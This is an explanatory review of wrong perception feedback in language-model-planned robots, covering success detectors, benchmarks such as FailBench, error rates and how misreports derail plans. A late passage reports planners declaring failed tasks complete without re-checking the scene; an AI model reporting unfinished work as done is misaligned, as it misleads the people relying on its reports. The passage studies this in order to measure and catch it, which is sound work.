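# Wrong perception feedback in robots planned by language models

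## How does the planner find out what happened, and how can the report be wrong?

In many robots, a language model called the planner decides what to do next, and other software controls the movement. The planner takes an instruction in ordinary words and breaks it into skills, which are short actions the robot can carry out on command, such as picking up a named object. Some planners work on text alone, while others are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The planner relies on a report from a sensor, another model or a person to determine whether a skill worked. This report can be wrong even when nobody means to mislead the robot. For example, a shadow can cause an image model to make a mistake, or a person can look in the wrong drawer.

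The example throughout is a kitchen robot that has been told to put an apple in a drawer. The apple is on the counter and the drawer is shut.

### From camera image to next step

The planner chooses a skill, such as "pick up the apple", and a controller turns those words into arm movements. In recent robots the controller is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into movements. Cameras record the result, sometimes along with sensors in the joints and gripper. Another component converts the recording into words or symbols. This may be a success detector, which judges whether the step achieved its aim, or an object detector, which lists what the camera shows. The planner reads this output and chooses again. If the pick succeeded, it continues with "open the drawer"; otherwise it can retry the same skill or replan. *A Pragmatist Robot* (2025)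 describes an apple partly behind a can, where the better plan is to clear the way first.

*PLanAR* (Guo, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to make the checking more explicit. It gives each skill a list of preconditions, which must hold before the robot acts, and a list of expected effects. For "put the apple in the drawer", the preconditions are that the gripper holds the apple and the drawer is open, and the effect is that the apple is in the drawer. A VLM checks the preconditions, the robot acts, and the VLM checks new images for the effect. If the VLM doesn't find the effect, the system retries the step or makes a new plan from its updated estimate of the state. A final check compares the scene with the goal.

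*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) contrasts two kinds of system. In the first, a VLM marks each fact true or false for a conventional planning program, so an engineer can check the written facts against the scene. In the second, the VLM chooses actions directly from the image, and a misreading may show up only as an odd plan.

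### Inner Monologue

The language version of this loop goes back to 2022. Planners of the time, such as Google's SayCan, produced steps as if each one would work. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) instead added text about the outcome to the planner's prompt as the robot worked, without retraining the language model. It used three kinds of feedback.

Success detection is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the last skill worked. Scene description is usually a list of nearby objects that the planner receives automatically, though it can also list the completed parts of the task. Human input comes from a person who answers the planner's question in their own words or interrupts. One worked example in the prompt teaches the planner to believe the person. The robot has emptied a drawer and asks whether it got everything. The person answers that the coke is still there, and the robot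 picks up the coke again, although its own record already had the coke on the table.

On a real tabletop, a version that looked at the scene only once, at the start, completed 20% of its runs, while a version with both object and success feedback completed 90%, with ten runs per task. In a kitchen, feedback raised the success rate from 30.8% for SayCan to 60.4% over 120 trials. Only the tabletop robot got all its feedback from automatic perception. In the kitchen, a person supplied the object lists, and in a third, simulated setting, the feedback came from the simulator's own data.

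Huang and colleagues discuss wrong feedback only briefly. When the detector misses a success, the robot makes extra attempts. When it misses a failure, the error adds "adversarial partial observability to the environment", meaning that the planner keeps working from a situation that does not exist. The kitchen system makes this worse because its detector added a "[success: no]" note after a failure and nothing after a success, so an undetected failure left the same text as a completed step. Huang and colleagues suggested, as future work, giving the planner a description of how uncertain each source is.

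Later systems kept the loop and moved more of it into large models. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as an algorithm in which the planner issues a command and a VLA carries it out until a stopping rule returns control. The rule can be a timer or a success detector, and a detector's verdict also determines when the planner gets its next turn. The study also found that planners did better with a text description built from boxes around the objects than with the raw image alone, so the wording of the scene description matters even for a planner that accepts images. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 uses one model to direct a VLA, monitor live video and judge when to move on. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call recognizing when a task is done one of robotics' hardest challenges.

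Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, reviewed 105 papers on language in robots and other situated agents. In 30 of them, an observed outcome demonstrably changed a later decision. They caution that an intermediate text being readable does not show that it matches the surroundings.

### Six errors, one apple

| Error | What is true | What the planner receives |
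|---|---|---|
| False success | The apple slipped from the gripper onto the floor | "Put the apple in the drawer: done" |
| Phantom failure | The gripper holds the apple | "Pick up the apple: failed" |
| Phantom object | The counter holds a red ball and no apple | "On the counter: apple" |
| Missed object | The apple is behind a cereal box | "On the counter: cereal box" |
| Wrong relation | The apple lies beside the drawer | "The apple is in the drawer" |
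| Mistaken human report | The drawer holds a tomato; the apple is still on the counter | A person says the apple is already in the drawer |

False successes often depend on small physical details. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) mentions a peg that stops just short of insertion and a gripper that appears closed but never makes contact. Phantom failures can involve more obvious mistakes. In tests of PLanAR, Guo and colleagues saw VLMs report that the object was not in the gripper after a successful pick.

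A list of objects can be wrong because it includes phantom objects or because it misses real ones. *EmbodiedEval* (2025) records both errors in models, which described things that were absent and overlooked small objects such as keys. Which error is more common depends on the detector. Huang and colleagues tried two object detectors on ten kitchen episodes. ViLD missed 28% of the objects, and about 14% of its detections were wrong. MDETR missed only 12.5%, but about 60% of its detections were wrong.

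An object can be missing from the list because the detector overlooked it or because it was hidden from every camera. *StopWatch* (2026), a study of robots that search for a named object, counts a miss only when the object is clearly in view. Azran and colleagues give an example of the second case, a bowl inside a closed cabinet. The planner gets the same list in both cases. Many conventional planning programs also treat any fact not known to be true as false, so if the apple was not seen, they plan as if there were no apple.

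The report can misstate the relations of objects that are present. In another case from Azran and colleagues, a radio is behind the robot's gripper, but the VLM's output describes the robot as holding a book. *StopWatch* counts a similar error, in which the perception model places a visible object closer than it is.

When the report comes from a person, that person can wrongly announce a success, name an object that isn't there or confuse two drawers. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) therefore treats a person's correction as a hypothesis until the robot's information confirms it, contradicts it or prompts an active check. The robot's own observations update its stored beliefs directly.

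The rows can also overlap. If a success detector mistakes "beside the drawer" for "in the drawer", the wrong relation produces a false success.

### When the report is not at fault

When the apple slips and the detector reports a failure, the skill has failed but the feedback is correct. *Guardian* (2025) lists common skill failures, such as a gripper that never closes and an imprecise grasp. The feedback is wrong if it reports success after a skill fails (a false success) or failure after a skill works (a phantom failure).

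The planner can also make a mistake when its information is correct. For example, it may be told that the drawer is shut and still order the robot to put the apple inside, an error that a better camera would not prevent. The checking prompt in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) classifies a plan to open an already open drawer as visual misperception, and a plan that skips a necessary earlier step as a missing prerequisite. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) also separates perception errors from reasoning and planning errors.

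A robot's behaviour does not always show whether the planner or its feedback was at fault. Huang and colleagues found that their planners sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that were not in the scene. A robot that reaches for an absent apple might have such a planner, or it might have a sound planner whose feedback wrongly listed an apple. An engineer can tell which by reading the text that the planner received. This is harder when the same VLM plans and judges the outcome, as in *A Pragmatist Robot*, where it compares images from before and after each action. That system still outputs its verdict separately, so an engineer can check it against the images.

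### Two error rates

Two probabilities describe how often a success detector is wrong:

- a = P(reported success given failure), the rate of false successes among failed steps
- b = P(reported failure given success), the rate of phantom failures among completed steps

The two error rates need separate numbers because a change that lowers one can raise the other. On the tabletop, Huang and colleagues counted a block as stacked if its detected centre lay within 3 cm of the target. They chose this margin, which is loose for a 4 cm block, because the centre of the detected box was often not the centre of the block. A tighter margin would catch more misplaced blocks, lowering a, but would also reject more good placements, raising b.

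The kitchen detector had a second stage to catch false successes. A first model estimated from the images before and after the skill whether the command had succeeded. If the estimate passed a threshold, a second model picked which of the robot's skills best matched the change between the images. The detector reported success only if that was the skill the planner had ordered. With the apple beside the drawer, the second model might pick "put the apple on the counter", which would block the false success. But this stage can only turn a "yes" into a "no", so it can lower a but not b.

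"False positive" and "false negative" can have opposite meanings in different papers. Huang and colleagues treat success as the positive class, so their false positive is a false success. Research on failure alarms tends to treat failure as the positive class. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both define a positive as an attempt that fails. In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026), a false negative is a task that failed without an alarm.

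| Event | Success is the positive class | Failure is the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Failed step, reported as done | False positive | False negative |
| Completed step, reported as failed | False negative | False positive |

"False positive" has another meaning in object detection, where *StopWatch* uses it for a phantom object. A "false positive rate of 5%" therefore means little unless the paper defines its positive class.

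### Balanced accuracy

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading when most steps succeed. Suppose the robot tries 100 times to put the apple in the drawer and succeeds 90 times. A detector that always reports success is 90% accurate but catches none of the 10 failures. A second detector catches 8 of the failures but recognises only 72 of the successes, so its accuracy is lower, at 80%.

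Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − b) + (1 − a)] = 1 − (a + b)/2

The detector that always reports success gets (1.00 + 0.00)/2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. The other gets (0.80 + 0.80)/2 = 0.80. Balanced accuracy stays the same whichever class is called positive, so it is safer than false positive rates for comparing papers. The best of the thirteen models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, so its a and b averaged 0.23.

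The score doesn't account for how common failures are, which affects how much to trust any single verdict. The second detector has a = b = 0.20. Over the 100 attempts, it reports 26 failures, 18 of which were actually successes, and 74 successes, only 2 of which were actually failures. If the skill worked only half the time, the same detector would report 50 successes, and 10 of them would be failures. The score also doesn't show which kind of error the detector makes. A detector with a = 0.40 and b = 0 misses 40% of failures, and one with a = 0 and b = 0.40 rejects 40% of good placements, but both score 0.80.

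## How often do success detectors give the wrong verdict?

FailBench (Navasardyan et al., September 2026) tests thirteen success detectors on recordings from many robots. The best detector's balanced accuracy averaged 0.77, but results varied widely between sets of recordings. The top score was 0.95 on one set of tabletop recordings, while no detector scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly recordings.

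### How a VLM judges an attempt

All thirteen detectors are VLMs that receive images of the attempt, the instruction and a question with two possible answers. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) prints its whole prompt, which describes the images as ordered frames from a video of a robot, states the instruction (for example, "Pick up the orange") and tells the model to decide between success and failure. The model must answer in a fixed format that a program can read. For the kitchen robot, the same prompt would contain frames of the arm moving from the counter to the drawer and the instruction "put the apple in the drawer".

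Detectors differ in the images they take and the form of their answer. *Guardian* (December 2025) is a VLM that compares pictures from before and after a single step. It writes out its reasoning, answers true or false, and names the kind of failure. RoboJev, which Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released in October, takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others. It writes no explanation. Instead, a program reads the scores z₁ and z₀ that the model assigns to the words "true" and "false" and turns them into a probability:

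P(success) = e^(z₁/T) / (e^(z₀/T) + e^(z₁/T))

Chen used separate recordings to set T to 0.9, so that the probabilities would better match the real outcomes. The released model also adds two tiny offsets to the scores. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as a success. Raising that threshold would lower a (false successes) and raise b (phantom failures).

How well a detector works depends heavily on which images it gets. On robots and laboratories new to it, RoboJev gave a random success a higher probability than a random failure 89% of the time. With only the final frames, this fell to 78%. *Guardian* reports a similar effect for the number of camera views. On simulated failures, a version with one view was right 63% of the time, and a version with four views was right 81% of the time. Pasting the four views into one image, which shrinks each of them, lowered this to 72%.

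### FailBench

Researchers usually test a failure detector on recordings from a single project, so the robot, the cameras and the definition of failure stay the same. To test detectors when these change, Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, 12 from real robots and two from simulators. They took 2,197 attempts from these, 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. A detector's verdicts are compared with the labels that came with each collection. The team inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

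About three quarters of the material is "organic", meaning that any failure happened on its own while a control program or a human operator was driving the robot. In the planned sources, someone made the mistake on purpose or followed a script that led to it. In the synthetic sources, researchers created the failures afterwards from existing recordings, for example by altering a successful one. One other source has no record of where its labels came from.

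Six of the thirteen detectors are general-purpose VLMs, and two are VLMs trained for robot work in general. The other five are purpose-built, meaning researchers further trained an existing VLM on robot failures. Each detector received the video, or 32 evenly spaced frames if it couldn't take video.

| Detector | Type | Mean balanced accuracy, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
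| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 |
| Guardian | Purpose-built | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Purpose-built | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 |
| ViFailback-8B | Purpose-built | 0.59 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Purpose-built | 0.51 |
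| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Purpose-built | 0.50 |

These averages weight every source equally, regardless of how many attempts it contributed. They exclude REFLECT, a set of 30 kitchen episodes, because it contains only failures, so balanced accuracy can't be calculated for it. Pooling all the attempts instead puts Gemma ahead of Gemini, 0.76 to 0.74, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The gap between general and purpose-built detectors is more certain, since every purpose-built detector scored below all the general ones except the smallest.

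### Visible motion and physical contact

The scores vary more by source than by type of robot. Gemma reached 0.95 on the tabletop recordings from RoboFAC. Gemini reached 0.89 on a set in which a robot moves items from one bin to another. In that set, 61 of the 67 failures were attempts that ran out of time.

Of the real-robot sources, the thirteen detectors scored lowest on REASSEMBLE, in which an operator steers a robot through fitting and removing parts on a standard task board. They averaged 0.52, and the best, Gemini, scored 0.60. In later runs on the same recordings, Gemma scored 0.61, and 0.65 when the team blacked out the background, which still means it was wrong about a third of the time.

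Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence that a verdict needs. A camera that covers the whole workspace easily shows a block moving across the table, but only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is seated or the gripper is closed. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *RUIBench* with a simulated robot folding a T-shirt, where a 2 cm misalignment covers about eight pixels.

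The assembly scores are solid, but there is less evidence for the general rule about contact. Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed some of the errors by hand and found that the detectors mostly caught a robot handling the wrong object and mostly missed slipped grasps and misplaced releases, but they didn't sort the whole benchmark this way. They also suggest that the assembly scores could have another explanation, because judging those tasks takes knowledge of that particular board.

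A separate experiment supports the idea that small visual differences are the problem. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models in June on eight simulated kitchen tasks, such as moving an object from a counter to a cabinet. The models had to tell progress from failure in images taken close together in time. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier methods did well when the images were far apart in time but much worse as the interval shrank. The team also fine-tuned a model on pairs of successful and failed attempts with the same starting position, and it was right 93.6% of the time. The images therefore contained the evidence needed, and a model could learn to use it, at least within one simulator.

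### Why simple checks can look nearly perfect

Those kitchen tasks were all pick-and-place, so the type of task doesn't make a verdict easy. What matters is how the attempts fail.

Suppose an engineer tests a detector on "put the apple in the drawer", and in every failed attempt the apple stays on the counter. A good VLM could get almost every verdict right, because the apple is large in the picture and its two possible positions are half a metre apart. Now suppose the failed attempts leave the apple resting on the drawer's front edge, or the gripper closes just beside it. With the same instruction and camera, the verdict now depends on a small patch of the image. A system such as PLanAR, which checks after each step whether the gripper holds the object, can do well on a test with obvious failures and still struggle with near misses.

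FailBench includes both kinds, across many cameras and robots. Gemini's scores on the benchmark's thirteen two-outcome sources range from 0.60 to 0.90, so a developer who tested Gemini on only one source could judge it very differently depending on which source they used.

The same difference appears in detectors that don't use a VLM's judgment. Bai and colleagues wrote simple checks for grasping and placing, based on the robot's own state and camera measurements. The checks agreed with human labels on 97.3% of grasps but only 80.0% of placements.

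### When the evidence is ambiguous

Some VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and Navasardyan and colleagues read some of these texts to find out what went wrong. Most came from Gemma, the strongest model whose reasoning they could see. Many correctly identified the doubtful detail but still concluded that the attempt had succeeded. After one failed attempt at stacking, the reasoning ended, "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The output included the question of whether the toy was inside, but reported success without answering it.

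Other errors directly contradicted the images. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty to the end, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In another, grapes seem to be in the gripper from one camera angle, while two other cameras show them on the table. Gemma had all three views and still answered "success".

This suggests that a VLM may report success unless there is proof of failure. However, the inspection followed no fixed protocol and covered a small share of the errors, mostly from one model. The pattern is worth testing, but this inspection is not enough to estimate a rate.

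Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when its verdict was wrong (1,868 characters) than when it was right (1,464). The abstract of FailBench presents this as evidence that more reasoning effort doesn't correct the bias, but the comparison can't establish that because the study didn't vary the effort. Difficult recordings may lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

*Guardian* reports a more direct test, which compared three versions of its detector. The first learned to answer immediately, from examples without reasoning, and judged 81% of steps correctly. The other two learned from written reasoning and both scored 83%, although only one of them wrote out its reasoning during the test. Training on reasoning therefore made this detector slightly more accurate, but writing it out during the test brought no further gain and increased the time per verdict from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds.

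### Detectors that lean towards failure

Some detectors lean towards failure instead of success. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answered "failure" to almost everything in FailBench. On the recordings from RoboFAC's own project, RoboFAC-7B correctly rejected all 30 failed attempts (a = 0) but also rejected 28 of the 30 successful ones (b = 0.93), for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Because it answers "failure" so often, it also caught all 30 failures in REFLECT, while RoboReward-8B caught none and Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector overall, caught 40%.

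Saurabh and colleagues found the two leans side by side in May 2026. They gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash 1,032 simulated videos, half of them failures. Their results come as precision (the share of "success" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true successes that the model recognises). With equal numbers of successes and failures, these convert to the two error rates:

b = 1 − recall

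a = recall × (1/precision − 1)

| Task | GPT-4.1: a | GPT-4.1: b | Gemini-2.5-Flash: a | Gemini-2.5-Flash: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Pick up an object | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Put an object in a container | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Put an object on another | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

GPT-4.1 rarely passed failed attempts but rejected many successful ones. Gemini mostly did the reverse, except when the robot put objects in a container. In a small pilot with the same prompt, four open models called every video a success. Confidence was little help in spotting GPT-4.1's and Gemini's errors, because both models assigned an average probability of more than 0.97 to their verdicts on every task, and that probability was only weakly related to how wrong they were.

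Whether a detector leans towards false successes or false failures can also change with the recordings. Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *I-FailSense*, tested Qwen2.5-VL in September 2025 on attempts in which the robot did something sensible that didn't match the instruction. With one camera in a simulator, its error rates work out at a = 0.59 and b = 0.08, so it passed most of the failures. On real recordings they were a = 0.10 and b = 0.52, so it rejected about half of the successes. An engineer who planned around false successes because of the simulator rates would have prepared for the wrong problem on the real robot.

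### Two attempts to improve the verdicts

Navasardyan and colleagues tried a majority vote because different detectors make different mistakes. For an average pair of detectors, both were wrong on only 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong. The vote of the three strongest scored 0.78, only slightly above the 0.76 of the best single model in that comparison, at about three times the cost. On the assembly recordings, the vote scored 0.55, while Gemini alone scored 0.60.

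A rough calculation shows why the gain was so small. Take three detectors that are right with probabilities 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69, the top three scores in FailBench, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.83

If the three models' errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 1.8% of the attempts, or 39 of the 2,197. They were all wrong on 134, so their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. If a hand hides the drawer from the camera, for example, a third model given the same picture can't see the apple either.

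Cropping worked somewhat better. One VLM received four frames and the instruction, but not the correct answer, and drew a rectangle around the part of the scene that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. A program then cropped the fixed cameras' images to that rectangle and left images from wrist cameras and other moving cameras whole. Finally, the detector judged the attempt with its usual prompt.

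With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts and spoiled 160 that had been right. The benefit depended heavily on the source:

| Recordings | Full image | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Google robot | 0.693 | 0.800 |
| RoboArena, several laboratories | 0.740 | 0.810 |
| REASSEMBLE, assembly | 0.567 | 0.591 |
| BridgeDataV2-Fail, household scenes | 0.780 | 0.740 |
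| PhAIL, bin to bin | 0.918 | 0.873 |

The largest gains came where the workspace was wide and the important object small. To test whether magnification was responsible, the team ran Gemma using Gemini's rectangles. Gemma averaged 0.768 with the full image and 0.787 with the crop. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle, without enlarging anything, gave 0.784, while enlarging the crop to full size gave only 0.774. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing distractions. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* guide for developers also recommends cropping or zooming in on small or unclear objects before sending an image.

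Cropping the image requires an extra model call, and about one verdict in five is still wrong. It also barely helps with judging contact, because a crop can't show whether the peg is seated if the full image doesn't.

### Tests on a detector's own data

Purpose-built detectors look much better in the papers that introduce them. *Guardian* reports an accuracy of 0.83 on simulated failures and 0.85 on BridgeDataV2-Fail. Both test sets came from the same process that generated the detector's training data. The detector scored 0.77 on UR5-Fail, which its researchers recorded on their own robot and left out of that training data.

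On FailBench's samples from BridgeDataV2-Fail and UR5-Fail, Guardian did about as well as its researchers had reported, but not on samples from the other sources. The last column gives the scores of InternVL3-8B, the general model from which the researchers built Guardian.

| FailBench source | Guardian | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeDataV2-Fail (Guardian's own) | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| UR5-Fail (Guardian's own) | 0.74 | 0.58 |
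| Robometer, five robot set-ups | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| RoboFAC, tabletop tasks | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, simulated | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| RoboReward, mixed robots | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| SimplerEnv, simulated Google robot | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| BotFails, staged kitchen mistakes | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| ArmnetBench, low-cost arms | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| RoboArena, several laboratories | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| REASSEMBLE, assembly | 0.53 | 0.50 |
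| RH20T, many operator-driven tasks | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| PhAIL, bin to bin | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Guardian and InternVL3-8B, the model it was trained from, both average 0.63 over all thirteen sources. Without Guardian's own two sources, Guardian averages 0.60 and InternVL3-8B averages 0.64. The extra training raised scores on data like the training data but lowered the average on the other eleven sources.

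The way Guardian's researchers created failure examples helps explain this. In simulation, they could alter the robot's movements, for example by keeping the gripper open. They couldn't do that with recordings of real robots that had already succeeded, so they either changed the instruction to one that didn't match the pictures or replaced the "after" picture with the "before" picture. A model can learn to spot a mismatched instruction or an unchanged scene without learning what a slipping grasp looks like.

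The other purpose-built detectors also scored below the models they came from. ViFailback-8B had the largest drop, scoring 0.59 where its original model scored 0.68. FailSense-Calvin-3B, which Grislain and colleagues trained on simulated recordings paired with the wrong instruction, scored 0.50 on FailBench. On their own test data, it was right 90% of the time. They also reported that it caught 89% of the failures in a different simulator, but that test contained no successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

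RoboFAC-7B's published accuracy of 80.6% is due largely to its test set, in which 79.7% of the attempts had failed. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the model's error rates on a balanced sample, then used them to calculate its expected accuracy on a set with that share of failures. They got 81.1%, so the published score is about what one would expect from a model that nearly always answers "failure".

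AHA, an earlier detector from 2024 that was trained only on simulated failures, was right 64% of the time on a set of real failures.

Specialised training can still be useful if a detector will only monitor one kind of robot, because the score on that robot is then the relevant one. Chen's training raised balanced accuracy from 0.88 to 0.95 on attempts by a low-cost arm called the SO-101. On robots and laboratories not in the training data, the trained model scored 0.78 and the original 0.79.

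### Newer models

FailBench's general models include GPT-4o, from 2024, and Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025. Chen's October 2026 comparison adds some of the strongest models of late 2026:

| Model | SO-101 arm, 268 attempts | Unfamiliar robots and laboratories, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

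RoboJev had an advantage because it received ten frames and any final views from other cameras, while the other three models received only four frames. Those three models also helped label some of RoboJev's training data, so RoboJev may have learned some of their mistakes.

The SO-101 attempts come from ArmnetBench, which is also a FailBench source. The best detector there scored 0.78, so the newer models may well have improved. But FailBench used only attempts by the control program with the highest success rate, while Chen's set covers seven programs, and a weaker program may fail in more obvious ways. Chen's set also includes 80 attempts at two tasks that RoboJev had not trained on, unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.96 on these, so some insertion tasks are easy to judge. The set doesn't include the REASSEMBLE recordings, so it can't show whether newer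 models do better on them.

On the unfamiliar robots, all four models were wrong about 21% to 26% of the time, roughly the error rate of the best detector in FailBench. Some attempts may be impossible for any model to judge from video alone. A person who labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets for Chen's study found 65 of them too unclear to judge.

Google's robotics models are harder to compare. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a success-detection test with one or several cameras, including a real-time version that accounts for the model's response time. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, reported better results in April. They caution that the single-camera and multi-camera tests use different examples, so the scores don't show how much an extra camera helps. The current version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July and judges success from video as well as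 still images, which should help it catch a spill or slip mid-action.

Hansen and Xu present their success-detection results only in a chart. The two numbers in their text measure other abilities, so they cannot be compared with a balanced accuracy from FailBench. One is 57.4% accuracy at sorting video frames into five levels of progress, where guessing would score 20%. The other is 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment when an event happens.

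A planner can also act as its own success detector by deciding when to declare the task finished. Bai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 30 simulated tasks. The planner ended 82.1% of failed runs with Claude Opus 5.5, and 70.9% of those with GPT-6 Astra, by declaring the task complete. In most of these cases, it had not looked at the scene again first.

The final images from these runs often contained enough evidence to show that a claim of success was false. On 23 of the tasks, the researchers gave these images to a separate judge with no memory of the attempt. It recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's, although in the second case the judge was also GPT-6 Astra. A fresh check can therefore catch many false successes that the planner misses. These percentages cover only false claims, so they don't measure how many properly finished tasks the judge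 would have rejected.

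## What does the robot do when a step's outcome is misreported?

The planner chooses its next command based on the last verdict, so the robot moves on too early after a false success and repeats or undoes finished work after a phantom failure. The damage depends on the task and on whether something later in the loop exposes the mistake.

### Moving on after a failed step

Suppose the kitchen robot's plan has four steps. On the second step, the gripper closes just beside the apple, but the success detector reports that the pick worked.

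| Command | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | The drawer opens | Done (correct) |
| Pick up the apple | The gripper closes on nothing and the apple stays on the counter | Done (false success) |
| Put the apple in the drawer | The empty gripper opens above the drawer | Done or failed |
| Close the drawer | The drawer shuts | Done (correct) |

The third command's precondition, that the gripper holds the apple, is now false, but the robot can still make the movement with an empty gripper. If the detector then correctly reports a failure, the problem appears to be in the placement rather than in the earlier step that was misreported. The planner's record still shows the apple in the gripper, so the planner may repeat the placement, which can't work until the robot goes back for the apple.

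If the detector also reports the placement as successful, the robot closes the drawer. This step does succeed, and it hides the inside of the drawer from the camera. The apple on the counter is then the only visible evidence against a final report of "task complete".

Guo and colleagues tested a similar situation with PLanAR on a real robot arm. The robot had to put three fruits into a bowl, and a person took the second fruit out of the gripper and put it back on the table. The team compared three versions that shared the same VLM, cameras and skills. In one, the VLM wrote a list of actions directly. Another followed a symbolic plan with preconditions and effects but never checked them. These two versions carried on as if the gripper still held the fruit, and they scored about the same.

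The full system checked the effect of the grasp, found that the fruit was missing and tried again. In the run that the paper illustrates, the system also detected that the next grasp had missed, and the robot eventually sorted all three fruits. Written preconditions therefore helped only when the system compared them with the scene. The two weaker versions received no feedback on the grasp rather than wrong feedback, but a false report of success would have left the same mismatch between the plan and the scene.

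*LADDER* (2026), a simulated benchmark of 145 tabletop tasks, measured how often robots move on too early. Each task has one to ten subgoals, each a single pick-and-place. Some of the systems had no success detector and went to the next subgoal after a fixed time or when the gripper reopened. These systems lost 32.6% to 43.4% of their subgoals by moving on before the subgoal was complete and never returning. Adding a VLM check and allowing retries cut this loss to 3.4%.

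Another system in the benchmark, PSP-Agent, checks its work with depth measurements and wrongly marked 16.2% of its subgoals as complete. One of its tests is whether the object has left its starting position, so an apple that the gripper had knocked across the counter would pass.

*FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a planner that can see the scene notices such mistakes without a detector. It took 20 placing and wiping steps that a four-legged robot with an arm had failed, rebuilt the information the planner had at each of those moments, and let the planner choose its next action again.

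| Information given to the planner | Failed steps it marked as done |
|---|---|
| A text status from the skill | 9 of 20 |
| The status and images from before and after | 6 of 20 |
| The status, the images and a separate VLM's verdict | 2 of 20 |

When the planner received only text, it often requested a picture, and it usually detected the failure after doing so. But when it received the pictures automatically, it still accepted almost a third of the failures as successes. The separate VLM received only the images and the claim it had to judge, such as "the object is on the table".

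This test can't measure how often the separate VLM misses a failure, because all 20 cases were failures that the VLM had already flagged and the team had confirmed by hand. In the last two cases, the planner moved on even though the VLM had correctly reported a failure.

### Repeating finished work

If the gripper is holding the apple but the detector reports that the pick failed, a retry usually starts by opening the gripper, which drops the apple, perhaps onto the floor. If the detector wrongly reports that the placement failed, the robot may take the apple out of the drawer to put it back in. If the same view keeps producing the same error, the robot repeats the step until it runs out of time or retries. It may then report failure even though the apple is in the drawer.

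In PLanAR's published pseudocode, when the check of an action's effect fails, the robot takes a new picture and returns to the same action, starting with its preconditions. If the robot picks up an apple but the VLM wrongly reports an empty gripper, the robot goes back to the preconditions for picking, one of which is that the gripper is empty. If the VLM now correctly finds the apple in the gripper, this precondition fails and the system makes a new plan, which takes some time but can start with the apple already held. If the VLM wrongly reports an empty gripper again, the robot tries to pick up the apple it is already holding. The pseudocode doesn't limit how many times this can repeat.

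Two wrong answers in a row are likely when a model is bad at recognising held objects. After the robot successfully picked up a packet of Oreos, GPT-5.2's output described the gripper as open and empty and marked all three expected effects as missing. After the robot picked up a can, a Qwen model's output listed a banana, a tennis ball and two containers, then stated that the scene contained no can. The model's failure to detect the can led to the false report that the pick had failed.

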